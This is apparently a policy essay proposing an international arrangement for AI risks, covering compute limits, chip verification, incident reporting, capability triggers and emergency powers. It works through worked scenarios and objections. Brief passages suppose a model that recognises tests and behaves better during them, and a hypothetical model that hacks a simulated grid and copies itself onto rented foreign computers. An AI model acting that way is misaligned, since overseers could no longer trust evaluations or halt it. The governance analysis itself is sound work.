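A limit of 10²⁷ operations looks enforceable because anyone trying to break it quickly would need about 100,000 chips, but a limit of 10²⁴ does not because the chips needed would fit in a shipping container. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a given ability takes, which moves the problem from the bottom row of the table towards the top. At the measured rate of improvement, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years, and 1,000 chips could then reach it in ten months.

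Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent checks: security features built into chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. An inspector could rerun part of a declared training run and see whether it gives the same result. Governments could start protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff fairly soon. The technical checks could probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

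Inspectors could check part of what a company reports about its safety tests. With access to the model, they could confirm that the company tested the version it uses, and they could repeat the tests. But they could not be sure that the model hadn't recognised the test and behaved better because of it. They also could not measure how quickly AI is improving itself. Sinha observes that a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering ordinary questions. Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement would therefore depend on people inside the company. Nobody can count the copies of a model once its weights have been published.

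### The parts of an arrangement

An arrangement for both kinds of risk could combine eight parts:

| Part | Risks | What members would do |
|---|---|---|
| Common incident reports | Near-term | Report serious failures and near misses in one format |
| Infrastructure standards | Near-term | Keep manual control, independent backups and a list of shared components |
| Capability triggers | Long-term | Tighten safeguards when tests cannot rule out a listed ability |
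| Verification | Long-term | Register large groups of chips and admit inspectors |
| Emergency powers | Long-term | Let a national agency stop a model or data centre quickly |
| Shared science | Both | Pool test results and incident data |
| Revision procedure | Both | Change limits and standards by vote |
| Help for poorer states | Both | Pay for testers, engineers and backup equipment |

The parts that deal with near-term risks could start first because countries would gain little by cheating on them. A country that hides a failure in its water system gains no lead over its rivals and loses the chance to learn from others. But many countries would be starting almost from nothing. The World Internet Conference found weak incident reporting and clear gaps in how countries learn from incidents, and in how they exchange information and hold exercises across borders.

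Members would need to agree on which incidents require an urgent call and which, like a faulty pump controller, can wait for a routine report to engineers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

For the long-term parts, members would have to agree on the tests as well as the triggers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Emergency powers could be fairly narrow. In a small trial by the same researchers, the only responses unique to the worst cases were ways of containing computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. A national agency could hold these powers under its own country's law, so no world body would need them, and each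 order could expire after, say, 14 days unless a court renewed it.

The revision procedure could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustments but would have to run faster. With a yearly review and six months' notice, a limit could be 18 months out of date, and the computation needed for a given ability falls nearly fivefold in that time. Members could allow for this by setting the limit five times lower at the start. They could also require revisions to win a majority among the countries that build leading models and a majority among those that do not. That would give the United States and China a strong position without leaving every decision to them.

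### A pump failure and a crossed threshold

Suppose water utilities in ten countries use the same AI tool to control their pumps, and an update makes it misread a common type of pressure sensor in hot weather. On Monday the pumps stop in a Moroccan city. The engineers switch to manual control, which the infrastructure standard requires them to practise, and the international fund has paid for the extra staff. They report the tool's version, the type of sensor and what they did. On Tuesday the same fault occurs at a utility in Spain.

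By Tuesday evening the warning has reached the other eight utilities, because the list of shared components shows who uses the tool. If the heat was going to hit one more utility each day, all eight escape. If it had hit all ten on Monday afternoon, the report would have come too late, and only manual control and independent backups would have helped. Scientists later find two similar cases in the pooled reports and, without anyone having had to inspect a data centre, the members vote to make suppliers try updates on a few utilities first.

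Suppose an American company tests an unreleased model, and the model breaks into a realistic copy of a power grid's control system in 2 of 20 attempts. The agreed threshold for safeguards is success in more than 10% of attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The company cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so the safeguards apply. The company keeps the weights on its most secure computers, limits who can use the model and tells the national agency.

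The agency tells the other members that a model may have crossed the threshold and which kinds of equipment need repair, but not how the attack works. Inspectors repeat some of the tests on a computer that both sides have checked. Chinese and European developers run the same tests on their own models. Meanwhile, power companies everywhere, including in countries that build no AI, repair the weak equipment. Rivals learn from the alert that such a model is possible, which might make them hurry, as in the race model, but keeping the finding secret would leave the power companies exposed to attack.

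If the model copied itself onto rented computers in Ireland and Singapore, agencies there could order the cloud companies to shut those computers down the same day, provided that their laws allowed it and someone was available to respond. If an employee had published the weights, members could not recall them and could only speed up the repairs.

### Objections

An authority that can inspect computers and stop companies could abuse its power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips, use technology that hides a model's details from inspectors, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Strict rules can also protect the companies that already lead. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and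 run it for their own benefit, but adds that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic fits this theory badly.

Smaller countries have their own reason for suspicion. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that countries outside the contest between the United States and China could lose influence over the rules. Sinha writes that, for India, every instrument that slows China also slows everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five countries a privileged position and has caused resentment for half a century. A double majority would reduce the problem, but the two countries with the most chips would still have the most influence.

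Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Someone who thought the delay would lower the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000 would still accept it, because that would prevent 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. This kind of calculation can justify almost any pause, and, as Sinha points out, the people who want the pause supply the estimate of the danger. This is a good argument for triggers that hold back only models with a listed ability, instead of slowing all of AI.

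The most serious objection is that nobody could enforce the long-term parts. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Trump has rejected global regulation altogether. Even if both governments agreed, inspectors could miss a site with tens of thousands of chips.

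But an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some cheating. If the shared danger is large enough to create a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers to comply as long as the other does, each needs only to think that the other will probably comply. If a government would still gain by racing ahead, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it when the penalty is more than twice the gain. Inspectors might be able to reach that chance for very large training runs because chip production is now concentrated in a few companies. Better algorithms are steadily making smaller runs harder to detect, so an agreement would be easier to enforce if governments began tracking chips before deciding what to limit.
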